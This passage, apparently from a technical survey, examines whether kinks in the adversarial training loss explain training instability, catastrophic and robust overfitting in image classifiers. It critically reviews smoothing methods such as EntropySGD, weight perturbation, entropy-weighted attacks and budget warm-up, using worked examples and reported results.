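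Liu and colleagues' Theorem 3 describes this effect for logistic regression, where no kink is involved. It shows that, with the norm of the weights fixed, curvature rises with the budget as long as the data stay correctly classified under attack. For an example with margin 3, a budget that lowers the margin to 2 raises the curvature factor p(1 − p) from 0.045 to 0.105. To correct for scale, Liu and colleagues divide the eigenvalues of their CIFAR-10 networks by the average loss at random parameters. But that average is between 2.303 and 2.308 for every budget, so the division barely changes the comparison.

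The schedules differ too. When Liu and colleagues' step size γ has fallen to 0.001, the sharpness limit 2/γ is 2,000, although momentum changes the exact value. Sharpness could therefore rise with the budget and still be far below the limit. Running Feng and Paudice's experiment with cross-entropy would be a simple test of how much the loss function matters.

Feng and Paudice support their finding with a two-parameter model whose loss is the Huber function of (a + δ)b. Without an attack, every point with ab = 0 is a minimum, and training can stop at a = 0 with b large and sharpness close to 2/γ. With an attack, any nonzero b lets the attacker raise the loss, so training drives b to zero. The sharpness at b = 0 is (|a| + ε)², and training also keeps |a| small. They prove that the final sharpness is at most of order γ + ε² if the step size is small, the starting point is suitable and the run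 never lands exactly on a kink. They leave open whether the same mechanism operates in networks.

Low sharpness doesn't mean that there are no kinks. With the attack frozen, the loss θδ has zero curvature in θ everywhere, yet training on it bounces forever. In Feng and Paudice's experiments, the adversarial loss began to oscillate at about the time when sharpness started to fall. If the frozen loss had been the whole story, a sharpness well below 2/γ should have made the steps mostly safe. Changes of attack could account for the oscillations. To check, one could split the change in loss at each step into two parts:

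φ(θ′) − φ(θ) = [ ℓ(θ′, x + δ) − ℓ(θ, x + δ) ] + [ ℓ(θ′, x + δ′) − ℓ(θ′, x + δ) ]

where δ and δ′ are the best attacks before and after the step. Frozen sharpness describes only the first bracket. If the loss rises although the first bracket is negative, the new attack is responsible, whether it switched or moved continuously.

### Cycling without kinks

Training can also fail to converge because the model and the attack are each optimised against the other's latest value. Suppose the loss is θδ, where θ is the model's parameter, δ is the attack, and both lie between −1 and 1. Suppose also that training fully minimises the loss over θ before each update to the attack. If δ = 1, the minimum is at θ = −1. The attack then changes to δ = −1, the model to θ = 1, and the attack back to δ = 1. The worst-case loss |θ| is 1 throughout, although θ = 0 would make it zero. Reducing the step size can't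 help, because θ still goes all the way to the minimum each time.

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that training may not converge when the classifier and the adversary alternate best replies to each other, even for a linear classifier on simple data with robust and non-robust features. The game still has a unique equilibrium, at which the classifier is robust.

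Small steps can also produce a cycle if the attack carries over from one update to the next. If both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size γ on the same loss, θδ, with no limits on θ and δ, each round multiplies θ² + δ² by 1 + γ². The pair therefore spirals outwards, even though the loss is smooth in both variables. Ordinary PGD training avoids this particular spiral because it searches for a new attack at every update.

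Alternating between training images can also make the parameters oscillate. If training alternates between two images with losses (θ − 1)²/2 and (θ + 1)²/2, and γ = 0.1, θ ends up moving between about 0.053 and −0.053. Using both images in every step removes this cycle, but it wouldn't stop the bouncing at a kink they share. Feng and Paudice used all their training images in every step, so cycling between images can't explain the oscillations they observed.

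## Two kinds of overfitting and how far nonsmoothness explains them

Adversarial training is prone to two kinds of overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained against a one-step attack loses its robustness to PGD, often suddenly, but still resists the one-step attack. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images slowly falls late in training while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising.

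Both effects can be large. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues (2025), a CIFAR-10 network classified 90.4% of images correctly under the one-step attack used in training, but 0.0% under a much stronger attack. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10. Some classified every training image correctly under ten-step PGD, but the best robust accuracy on test images was 65%.

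### How a one-step attack overshoots

For L2 and L-infinity attacks, Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes overfitting to attacks of the wrong length. The full-length attack fails, but a shorter one in the same direction succeeds.

A small example shows how training can produce this. Let t be the share of the budget that the attack uses, and let the wrong class lead the correct one by

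s(t) = −1.5 + 2t + b(t − 2t²), with t between 0 and 1

where b is a trainable parameter. The model is wrong when s is positive, and the loss is log(1 + e^s). At t = 0 the slope of s is 2 + b, so for any b above zero a one-step attack goes straight to t = 1. There s is 0.5 − b, so every training step raises b.

| b | s at the one-step attack | Highest s | Share of the budget at the highest s |
|---|---|---|---|
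| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | −5.5 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −9.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 14 | −13.5 | 0.79 | 0.29 |

At first the training works, and at b = 2 no attack succeeds. As b grows further, the loss curves more sharply along the attack direction. By b = 10, an attack that uses 30% of the budget fools the model, while the one-step attack overshoots the peak and reaches a point where the model is more confident than on the unaltered image. Training against the true maximum would settle at b = 2, because training on the worst attack reduces b when it is larger than 2.

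The exact loss φ has no kink in this example. The failure comes entirely from the gap between φ and the loss at the attack used in training. However, the example doesn't explain why the collapse is so fast. Zhong and colleagues note that with L2 and L-infinity attacks, a network can go from partly robust to fully fooled by multi-step attacks within a few updates.

### Sparse attacks

Zhong and colleagues studied sparse attacks, also called L0 attacks, which can change each chosen pixel by any amount. They tested networks with Sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of strong sparse attacks, which could change up to 20 pixels per image. Networks trained with a one-step attack had a robust accuracy of 0.0%, compared with 36.2% for those trained with a 20-step attack.

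Overshooting doesn't explain this collapse. When the one-step attack was shrunk to a fifth of its length, the network still classified 69.1% of images correctly, compared with 77.5% of unaltered images. The successful attacks changed different pixels. The one-step attack was therefore searching the wrong part of the allowed set, and methods that only correct its length did not solve the problem.

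The collapse also looked different in that accuracy on unaltered images fluctuated throughout training, which Zhong and colleagues took as a sign of a nonsmooth loss. They estimated the ten largest eigenvalues of the loss's second-derivative matrix and found that they were larger for L0 training with a one-pixel budget than for L1, L2 and L-infinity training with their usual budgets. The eigenvalues also grew with the L0 budget. Of the networks compared, only those trained against L0 attacks collapsed.

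This comparison has a serious confound, because the network for each norm was trained with a different method. The L-infinity network, for example, was trained with GradAlign, which is designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Also, large eigenvalues measure curvature between kinks, so they aren't direct evidence of kinks.

More attack steps did not always prevent the collapse either. The usual 20-step method stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it. Without this rule, 20-step training with a budget of 40 pixels still collapsed, and the training gradients became very large. So too few steps can't be the whole explanation. The large gradients could be a symptom of the collapse as well as its cause.

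### Did smoothing prevent the collapse?

Zhong and colleagues then changed the training loss to make it smoother. One change mixed the adversarial loss with the loss on clean images. Another used soft labels, which replace the certain label "cat" with a running average of the network's earlier predictions. They also used TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that minimises

clean loss + β · (the largest divergence between the predictions for x and x + δ)

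The divergence measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and β sets the weight of robustness. All the results below come from one-step training.

| Training loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial loss | 0.0% |
| Mixture of clean and adversarial loss | 2.6% |
| Ordinary adversarial loss with soft labels | 29.3% |
| TRADES, with an attack that maximises cross-entropy | 31.0% |
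| TRADES, with an attack that maximises the divergence | 55.4% |
| TRADES with the cross-entropy attack, more soft labels and random noise | 63.0% |

The last method took 50 minutes, while a 20-step version of TRADES with the same additions took almost five and a half hours and reached 65.5%. So one-step training against sparse attacks can now come close to multi-step training, but it still fails completely without such measures.

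The gains are real, but the table is poor evidence that gradient jumps cause the collapse. According to Zhong and colleagues' theorems, mixing in the clean loss tightens the bound on how abruptly the gradient can change, while soft labels only limit how steep the loss is and leave that bound unchanged. If gradient jumps were the main cause, the mixture should have helped more than soft labels, but it still collapsed and soft labels prevented the collapse. The two TRADES rows also use the same training loss and differ only in the attack, yet their results are 24.4 points apart.

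Soft labels can help without removing any kink. In the example with t and b, a label that gives the wrong class a probability of 10% stops b at about 2.7, because lowering s further at the one-step attack would increase the loss. At that value of b, the model still resists every attack on the line. The L0 study therefore shows that these changes to training prevent the collapse, but it shows only a correlation between the collapse and nonsmoothness.

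### Similar failures in TRADES

Multi-step training can fail in a similar way. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. The table gives the accuracy of two of these networks under three attacks.

| Run | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
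| Regular | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network is only about half as robust as the stable one, even though it does better against PGD. Square Attack doesn't use gradients and succeeds where PGD fails, which suggests that the network's gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking. Li and colleagues also used a linear approximation at PGD's final point to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the box. This estimate jumped in the unstable run, so PGD was no longer getting close to a local maximum.

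A run counted as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With β = 3 and a training step size of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable with batches of 128 images, seven with batches of 256 and none with batches of 512.

Kinks in the loss could explain some of this. When one failure began, the gradient of the divergence term spiked in several batches, and the direction of the full gradient changed sharply over single training steps. Small batches also average over fewer attacks, so a switch in any one of them has more effect, but small batches increase ordinary gradient noise too.

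Kinks explain the effect of β less well. When an attack switches, the jump in the gradient is proportional to β, so a smaller β should make training steadier. With batches of 128 and a step size of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1 but only one was at β = 6.

Li and colleagues instead suggest that the network overfits the attack that TRADES uses. In some epochs, accuracy was higher on attacked training images than on clean ones, as in the L0 experiments. Some runs later recovered on their own, with a small drop in clean training accuracy.

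### Robust overfitting and algorithmic stability

Robust overfitting also affects ordinary PGD training. Xiao and colleagues observed it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On all but ImageNet, they trained for 200 epochs, and robust test accuracy began to fall around epoch 100.

Overfitting remains a problem in adversarial training. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 models on seven datasets. Adversarial training gave better robustness to worst-case attacks than methods based on random perturbations, but a larger gap between training and test performance.

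One theoretical explanation uses algorithmic stability. An algorithm is stable if replacing one of its n training examples hardly changes the model it produces. If the loss on any given input also hardly changes, the model can't do much better on an example just because it was trained on that example. A bound on this change in loss therefore also bounds the expected gap between training and test loss.

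We can see where kinks in the loss matter by comparing two models trained from the same initial parameters on datasets that differ in one example. Each training step uses one randomly chosen example. We assume that the loss is convex in θ and changes by at most G per unit change in θ.

1. With probability 1 − 1/n, both models train on the same example. If the loss is smooth and the step size γ is at most 1/C_θθ, this step can't move them further apart.
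2. With probability 1/n, they train on different examples. Each model moves by at most γG, so the distance between them grows by at most 2γG.
3. After T steps, the expected distance is at most 2γGT/n, which shrinks as the dataset grows.
4. For the adversarial loss, Liu and colleagues' gradient bound has the extra constant η = 2εC_θx. Now even a step on the same example can add γη to the distance.

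The expected distance is then at most γT(η + 2G/n), and multiplying by G bounds the gap in loss. The term γTη doesn't contain n, so more data doesn't reduce it.

The loss |θ| shows how step 4 can happen. If two models at 0.01 and −0.01 each take a step of size 0.1 on it, they move to −0.09 and 0.09, and the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18. But the next step returns them to where they started, so adding γη at every step overestimates the distance in this case.

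*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) uses a bound for nonsmooth convex losses that grows more slowly, with a term of order Gγ√T. It holds because the two gradients of a convex loss on a shared example satisfy (g − g′) · (θ − θ′) ≥ 0, so the squared distance can grow by at most γ²‖g − g′‖² in one step. That bound doesn't depend on the budget ε. Xiao and colleagues' lemma on approximately smooth convex functions adds this dependence by limiting the growth to 2γ²η² per step. The kinks then contribute at most √2 · γη√T to the distance.

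With G = 1, γ = 0.01, η = 0.1, n = 50,000 and T = 10,000, the ordinary term is 0.004. The kink term is 10 in the first bound and 0.14 in the second.

Both papers also prove lower bounds, which show that kinks can make training less stable. Xiao and colleagues' lower bound contains a term of order γη√T, so for convex losses the second bound has the right growth rate. But the proofs rely on specially constructed losses and datasets, so they don't show that neural networks trained on images behave this way.

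### Does instability explain the fall in test accuracy?

Xing and colleagues give one reason kinks might matter more late in training. When a model fits an example almost perfectly, the input gradient is close to zero and gives the attacker no preferred direction. In linear regression, as we saw, φ has a kink exactly where the model fits the unaltered input.

The timing of robust overfitting doesn't fit the stability bound well. Xiao and colleagues used a training step size of 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The bound grows with the sum of the step sizes, and the first 100 epochs contribute about 95% of it. Test accuracy started falling only when the steps became ten times shorter, which should also have reduced any bouncing across kinks.

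When Xiao and colleagues also trained with a constant step size of 0.01, robust test accuracy fell faster with larger budgets, as the bound predicts. But the same pattern can appear when the loss has almost no kinks. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* tested logistic regression on a network of ten agents, each with ten training examples, using L2 attacks. The loss has a kink only where all the weights are zero, yet the gap between training and test loss grew with both the budget and the number of steps. The paper's bound includes the constant 2εC_θx even though the bound assumes a unique best attack, which rules out switches between tied attacks.

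Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of bound to compare training methods. Part of the constant in their bound comes from the proof, as in Zhong and colleagues' bound, since the constant stays positive even when the perturbation budget is zero.

Fitting every training attack also doesn't have to ruin robustness on new images. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) constructs infinitely many large networks that have almost no adversarial training error and still generalise well, if the classes are well separated and the budget is suitable. This construction does not establish whether gradient-based training finds such networks.

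### The role of sign steps

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, attribute overfitting to the perturbation PGD returns, and in particular to its sign steps. They measure how much the perturbation changes per unit of change in θ, counting only pairs of parameters more than a minimum distance apart so that a jump doesn't make the ratio infinite. If this ratio is bounded for the attack used in evaluation, their bound on the generalization gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, but for sign steps the bound approaches a constant as n grows.

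For nonconvex losses, this bound grows at least as fast as 2^T over T training steps, even if the attack never moves. After 100 steps that factor is about 10^30, which no dataset is large enough to offset. Tian and Mao acknowledge that an upper bound may not explain poor generalisation, so their experiments matter more than the bound.

They replaced the sign of g with the smooth function tanh(ωg), which approaches it as ω grows. With ω = 100,000, test error on CIFAR-10 rose after epoch 100 as usual. With ω = 10 it didn't, and the gap between training and test error was much smaller.

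The smoother attack was also weaker, and networks trained with it remained vulnerable to sign-step PGD even on their training images. Input gradients are small, so tanh(10g) may produce very short attack steps. Training would then be closer to ordinary clean training, and a smaller gap would be unsurprising.

Another of their experiments helps separate smoothness from strength. They tried a family of update rules with a parameter p, always clipping the result to the same L-infinity box. With p = 2, the rule divides the gradient by its length, which is continuous except where the gradient is zero. With p = 1, it moves only the entry with the largest gradient, so it jumps whenever a different entry becomes the largest. Test error rose late in training for p = 2 but not for p = 1, the opposite of what we would expect if jumps in the attack caused robust overfitting.

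Tian and Mao explain the trend with a lower bound on the rule's Lipschitz constant. The bound is smallest at p = 1, but the constant itself is infinite there because of the jumps. Attack strength is a simpler explanation, since each step with p = 1 changes only one of the 3,072 numbers in an image. A better test would compare sign steps with a continuous attack of equal strength, such as Yang and colleagues' method, which adds up raw gradients and clips only a copy.

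### Do flatter models generalise better?

If roughness in the parameters caused robust overfitting, flatter networks should have smaller gaps between robust training and test accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested this on their 1,344 networks, which differed in architecture, training method, batch size, data and other settings. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the networks identically and −1 if the rankings are opposite. They measured sharpness as the increase in loss after a small, deliberately harmful change to the weights. The last column compares only networks with similar adversarial training loss.

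| Measure on the training images | Correlation with the gap | At similar adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training loss | −0.78 | – |
| Sharpness on clean images | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Sharpness on attacked images | −0.22 | 0.05 |
| Local Lipschitz constant in the input | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| Length of the input gradient on clean images | −0.42 | −0.35 |

Sharpness is a poor predictor of the gap. Among networks trained without early stopping that had a low adversarial training loss, the sharper ones even had smaller gaps. Another flatness measure, based on how large a weight change the network tolerates on attacked images, had a correlation of 0.59 with the gap. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to the measure separating robust networks from non-robust ones. Among networks with similar adversarial loss, the correlation fell to −0.19.

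Some measures worked only in particular settings. Boundary thickness, which describes how gradually predictions change between a clean image and its adversarial example, predicted the gap well for networks trained by standard adversarial training, but not across all the training methods together.

A small gap also doesn't imply robustness, since a network that fails on every attacked image in both training and testing has a gap of zero. This helps explain why the networks that fitted their training attacks best had the largest gaps. The study can't test whether the effect of kinks grows with the attack budget ε, because all the networks were trained with the same ε.

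There is also a theoretical reason not to expect a simple relationship between flatness and robustness. The 2026 conference paper *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* proves that flatness in the parameters of the network's penultimate layer implies robustness only close to the data. Robustness further away requires the loss to curve sharply as the input leaves the region where real data lie. The paper also finds that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the model is confidently wrong.

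None of these measures isolates the kinks caused by a change of attack. To test their role directly, researchers could count how often the strongest known attack on each training image switches during training, then check whether networks with more switches have larger gaps at the same adversarial training loss.

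## Methods that smooth the loss or steady the attack

If abrupt gradient changes make adversarial training harder, one can average the loss over nearby parameters, change the inner maximisation so that its solution moves steadily, or start training with a small perturbation budget. Many such methods raise robust accuracy, typically by one to three percentage points on CIFAR-10. But most also regularise the model, so the gains alone don't show that abrupt gradient changes were the problem.

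### Averaging over nearby parameters

EntropySGD, which Chaudhari and colleagues designed for ordinary training, replaces the loss at θ with a kind of average over nearby parameters θ′. Applied to adversarial training, it minimises

S(θ) = −log ∫ exp( −φ(θ′) − (κ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² ) dθ′

where φ is the training loss and κ sets how strongly the average favours parameters close to θ. Kanai and colleagues prove that S is smooth on any bounded set of parameters, even if φ has kinks, as long as φ is never negative. The argument has three steps.

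1. Treat the expression inside the integral as a probability density for θ′, after rescaling, and let m(θ) be its mean. Differentiating S gives ∇S(θ) = κ(θ − m(θ)).
2. A change in θ affects this density only through the squared distance. The derivative of m(θ) is therefore κΣ(θ), where Σ(θ) is the covariance matrix of θ′.
3. The second-derivative matrix of S is then κI − κ²Σ(θ), where I is the identity matrix. It contains no derivative of φ, and Σ(θ) is finite because the squared distance makes the density fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian.

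For φ(θ) = |θ| and κ = 100, the slope of S rises by at most 7.6 per unit of θ, so by the descent lemma any training step with a step size below about 0.26 lowers S. Averaging biases the minimum when a kink is steeper on one side. For example, if φ is −θ to the left of zero and 3θ to the right, the same averaging moves the minimum from 0 to about −0.06.

Nobody can compute the integral for a deep network. EntropySGD instead runs 20 or 30 noisy training steps, each with a slight pull back towards θ, and then moves θ towards the running average of the weights from those steps. Sampling from the density above would require added noise about 14,000 times larger than Kanai and colleagues used. Apart from the noise of random batches, their inner loop is mostly ordinary training followed by averaging, so the experiments test the theorem only loosely.

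The table gives their robust accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and under 20-step PGD on the other datasets. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is a method for finding flatter minima.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | EntropySGD | AWP | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0% | 49.2% | 49.9% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9% | 53.3% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 59.3% | 59.9% |
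| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 27.7% | 28.7% | 31.0% | 30.9% |

EntropySGD helped in every row when used alone, and its running time was almost the same as that of ordinary training. With TRADES the gain was smaller, from 52.9% to 53.4%. All these figures are probably a little high, because the stopping point was chosen using robust accuracy on the test images. Plots of the adversarial loss around the trained networks didn't show consistently flatter surfaces with EntropySGD, and plotting S itself would have taken too much computation.

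Another result offers tentative support for smoothing. With TRADES and AWP, switching from EntropySGD back to ordinary steps at epoch 150 raised robust accuracy from 55.8% to 56.3%. Kanai and colleagues infer that nonsmoothness matters most early in training, when steps are large. But the two runs also used different averaging rates, which could account for the half-point gain.

### Perturbing or averaging the weights

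AWP attacks the weights as well as the images. It minimises the maximum of φ(θ + v) over changes v to the weights θ. In each layer, the norm of v is a fixed fraction of the norm of the weights, 0.5% or 1% in these experiments. The search for v adds about 8% to the training time.

AWP doesn't remove kinks from the loss, and it can add some because it takes another maximum. For the smooth loss (θ − 1)², with v at 1% of |θ|, the slope of the AWP objective jumps from about −0.02 to 0.02 at θ = 1. In every row of the table, AWP matched EntropySGD within the noise or beat it, and on CIFAR-100 its gain was three times as large. A method can therefore achieve gains of this size without smoothing the loss.

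Weight averaging is simpler still. Training proceeds as usual while the program keeps a running average of the parameters, which it then uses in place of the latest ones. On the loss |θ|, where a fixed step γ makes θ alternate between a and a − γ, the average is a − γ/2. Its loss is γ/4 for a typical a, half the typical loss of the latest parameters. The kink remains, but alternating across it raises the loss less. Averaging requires only memory for a second copy of the network and a little arithmetic. However, it also cancels ordinary batch noise on a smooth loss, so its success is little evidence about kinks either.

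### Smooth activations

Replacing ReLUs with a smooth function removes the kinks inside the network, but the attack can still switch between peaks, as it did in the softplus version of the two-peak network.

Xie and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, where a smooth activation raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 33.0% to 42.3% without extra computation. In another experiment, they kept the network's ReLUs and used a smooth substitute only when computing gradients. This raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points when applied only in the attack, 2.8 points when applied only in the parameter update, and 3.9 points when applied in both. The model's outputs were still those of a ReLU network, so better gradients seem to help on their own. This is good evidence about ReLU kinks, but not about kinks caused by a change of attack.

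### A penalty that leaves one peak

Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, drop the hard budget and charge the attacker for distance. With a squared L2 penalty, the inner problem is to maximise

ℓ(θ, x + δ) − (ρ/2)‖δ‖²

If ρ is larger than C_δδ, the Lipschitz constant of the input gradient, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature and the expression is strongly concave. It then has only one peak, so the maximizer cannot switch between peaks. The peak moves by at most C_θx/(ρ − C_δδ) per unit change in θ, and the worst-case value is smooth with constant C_θθ + C_θx²/(ρ − C_δδ). The network must be smooth, because no penalty of this kind can make an upward ReLU kink concave.

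This method weakens the attacker. The earlier two-peak loss, −4(δ² − 1/4)² + θδ, has a second derivative of at most 4, so ρ = 6 is enough to leave a single peak. At θ = 0 that peak is at δ = 0, the low point between the original two peaks, so the attacker doesn't change the input. At θ = 0.5 it chooses δ = 0.19, although the worst attack is at 0.55. Training against such attacks is smooth, but it protects against little more than small changes.

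### Spreading the attack over several peaks

An entropy term can smooth the switch while keeping both peaks. In the two-peak example, hold the attacks at −1/2 and 1/2, so that their losses are −θ/2 and θ/2 and the exact maximum is |θ|/2. Now let the attacker put weight w on the right-hand attack and 1 − w on the other, and maximise

wθ/2 − (1 − w)θ/2 + λH(w), with H(w) = −w log w − (1 − w) log(1 − w)

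The entropy H is largest when the weights are equal. Setting the derivative in w to zero gives θ = λ log(w/(1 − w)), so

w = 1/(1 + e^(−θ/λ))

The maximum value is λ log(e^(θ/2λ) + e^(−θ/2λ)), and its slope in θ is w − 1/2.

| θ | Slope of the exact maximum | w for λ = 0.05 | Slope for λ = 0.05 | Slope for λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.02 | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| −0.05 | −0.5 | 0.27 | −0.23 | −0.49 |
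| 0 | Jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The slope changes fastest at θ = 0, at a rate of 1/(4λ), which is 5 for λ = 0.05 and 25 for λ = 0.01. By the descent lemma, a training step of 0.1 requires a rate below 20, so training settles at zero with λ = 0.05 but keeps bouncing with λ = 0.01. A small λ keeps the smoothed loss closer to the true maximum but smooths too little for long steps.

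The same calculation works when the attacker can choose any probability distribution over the allowed attacks. The curvature of the smoothed loss is the average curvature over the attacks plus the variance of their gradients divided by λ. Since two gradients differ by at most 2εC_θx, the smoothed loss has a Lipschitz gradient with constant C_θθ + (εC_θx)²/λ. DDi also mixes attacks, but only to choose a direction, without changing the loss.

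Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) train against distributions of this kind in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*. They prove a version of Danskin's theorem in which the worst-case value has a gradient wherever the best distribution is unique. If all distributions are allowed, the best one is always unique, because the expected loss is linear in the distribution and the entropy is strictly concave. In practice they use a restricted family, in which each entry of the attack is a Gaussian variable squashed into the box. When λ is small, a distribution from this family can't cover two separate peaks well, so the best one concentrates on a single peak. Ties between peaks, and switches from one to another, can then return.

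Their explicit version raised robust accuracy from 48.26% to 50.56% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.49% to 27.13% on CIFAR-100. An image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack they tried. Each attack step averages five sampled gradients, so training takes about five times as long as with PGD. A faster version, in which a second network predicts the distribution, reached 50.04% on CIFAR-10.

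Entropy also favours wide peaks over high ones, and the effect can be enormous in 3,072 dimensions, where a peak half as wide in every direction has only 1/2^3072 of the volume. Dong and colleagues used a λ of 0.01. If λ multiplies the full entropy, as in their formula, the narrow peak's loss would have to be 21 higher for the two peaks to receive equal weight. They found that more entropy generally helped up to a point, but too much reduced robustness.

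### Giving the attacker a different objective

In BETA, short for "best targeted attack", Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the correct one. This avoids attacks that raise the cross-entropy without fooling the model. Like other targeted attacks, BETA searches once for each wrong class, nine times on CIFAR-10, and keeps the attack with the largest difference. The model still trains on cross-entropy.

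BETA doesn't make the training loss smoother. In ordinary adversarial training, two tied attacks have the same loss, so an exact attacker causes a kink at worst when it switches between them. With BETA, two attacks can tie on the logit difference but have different cross-entropies. Suppose one attack leaves "dog" and "cat" with probability 0.5 each, and another leaves "dog" and three other classes with 0.25 each. The logit difference is zero for both, but the cross-entropy is 0.69 for the first and 1.39 for the second, so the training loss jumps when the attacker switches. Danskin's theorem also doesn't apply, because the attack doesn't maximise the loss that the model minimises.

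Even so, BETA almost eliminated robust overfitting in their experiments. Against ten-step PGD, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with PGD fell from 46.7% at its best checkpoint to 39.9% at the end of training, while the accuracy of one trained with BETA fell from 45.7% to 45.4%. Against APGD, the PGD-trained network fell less, from 44.4% to 42.6%, and the BETA-trained network fell from 44.3% to 44.1%. Oddly, the PGD-trained network's final accuracy was higher against APGD, which is usually the stronger attack, so the size of BETA's benefit is uncertain. Still, if kinks were the main cause of robust overfitting, a method that allows jumps should not have reduced it.

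An appendix by Robey and colleagues proposes a smooth version, which weights the attacks on different classes by entropy, as shown above. The smoothed objective is an upper bound on the original, not a lower bound as they describe it, because adding a positive entropy can only raise the maximum. Subtracting the constant (log 9)/μ, where 9 is the number of wrong classes and μ is their temperature parameter, gives a lower bound without changing the weights. The smoothing doesn't help when several peaks belong to the same wrong class, because each class still contributes a single attack.

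Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, make a smaller change, replacing the loss that the attacker maximises. Let z be the network's output in a two-class problem, with its sign chosen so that z is positive when the prediction is correct. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), and their attacker maximises the reflected loss −log(1 + e^z) instead. Both losses fall as z rises, so the same attacks maximise both, and φ keeps all its kinks.

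The two losses differ in the length of their input gradients. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the usual loss multiplies the gradient of the output by 0.01 and the reflected loss multiplies it by 0.99. When the prediction is confident, an attack that uses raw gradients therefore moves the input much further with the reflected loss, while an attack that uses only their signs is unaffected. The paper's tests on handwritten zeros and ones fit this. Against a normally trained network, the fast gradient sign method had the same success rate with either loss, but the success rate of L2 PGD rose from 0.3% to 25.6% with the reflected loss.

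They prove that L2 PGD on the reflected loss finds an effective attack against a network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope where a ReLU is flat. The theorem allows the loss to have several peaks, but it requires that some attack within the budget fool the network by a margin large enough to outweigh the network's nonlinearity. In a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 with 32 attack steps aimed at the most likely wrong class, robust accuracy was 48.8% with the reflected loss and 48.9% without it, so more reliable convergence in theory brought no gain there.

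### Changing the budget or the step

Since the bound on the jump in the gradient is 2εC_θx, a smaller budget means smaller jumps. Liu and colleagues therefore increase the budget during training. In their linear schedule the budget in epoch d is

ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D

where D is the length of the warm-up, and the program clips the result to lie between zero and the target. A cosine schedule follows an S-shaped curve instead. They also tried restarting both the budget and the training step size twice during training, saving a network at the end of each period and combining the three for predictions. The table converts their error rates under APGD with the DLR loss into robust accuracy.

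| Setting | Constant budget | Cosine | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, ε = 0.4 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 41.4% | 41.1% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 43.4% | 44.2% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, restarts and three networks | 43.4% | 44.2% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, restarts and three networks | 49.0% | 49.5% | 49.3% |

Warm-up requires no extra computation and usually adds about a percentage point or less on CIFAR-10. The restarts and the three networks, with the budget held constant, give the largest improvement, from 43.4% to 49.0%, but they triple the computation needed for each prediction.

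Warming up the perturbation budget doesn't permanently remove any kinks in the loss, because the budget ends at its full value. It most plausibly fixes the slow start of training under large budgets. On MNIST, Liu and colleagues found that warming up the training step size didn't bring similar benefits. If the problem had been bouncing across kinks, shorter early steps should have helped too.

*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* (Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2022) reports that adversarial training produces longer and more variable gradients than clean training. Its method, ENGM, limits how much each example can contribute to the batch's average gradient, so one image with a huge gradient can't dominate the step. A faster variant estimates the length of each image's parameter gradient from its input gradient, which avoids computing a separate parameter gradient for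 every image. Limiting each example's contribution can soften the effect of a single image whose attack has switched, but it can't remove the switch, and it changes nothing on the loss |θ|, where every gradient already has length 1. ENGM improved several training methods and reduced robust overfitting, but limiting outliers would help with any source of noisy gradients, not only switching attacks.

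### Smoothing or regularisation?

Some of the gains shrink when the baseline is better regularised. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues improved accuracy under 100-step PGD by 2.3 points in their main comparison. The gain was 0.8 points, from 54.2% to 55.0%, over a baseline with early stopping and a well-chosen weight decay, which penalises large weights. The second comparison also used a larger network, which may explain part of the difference.

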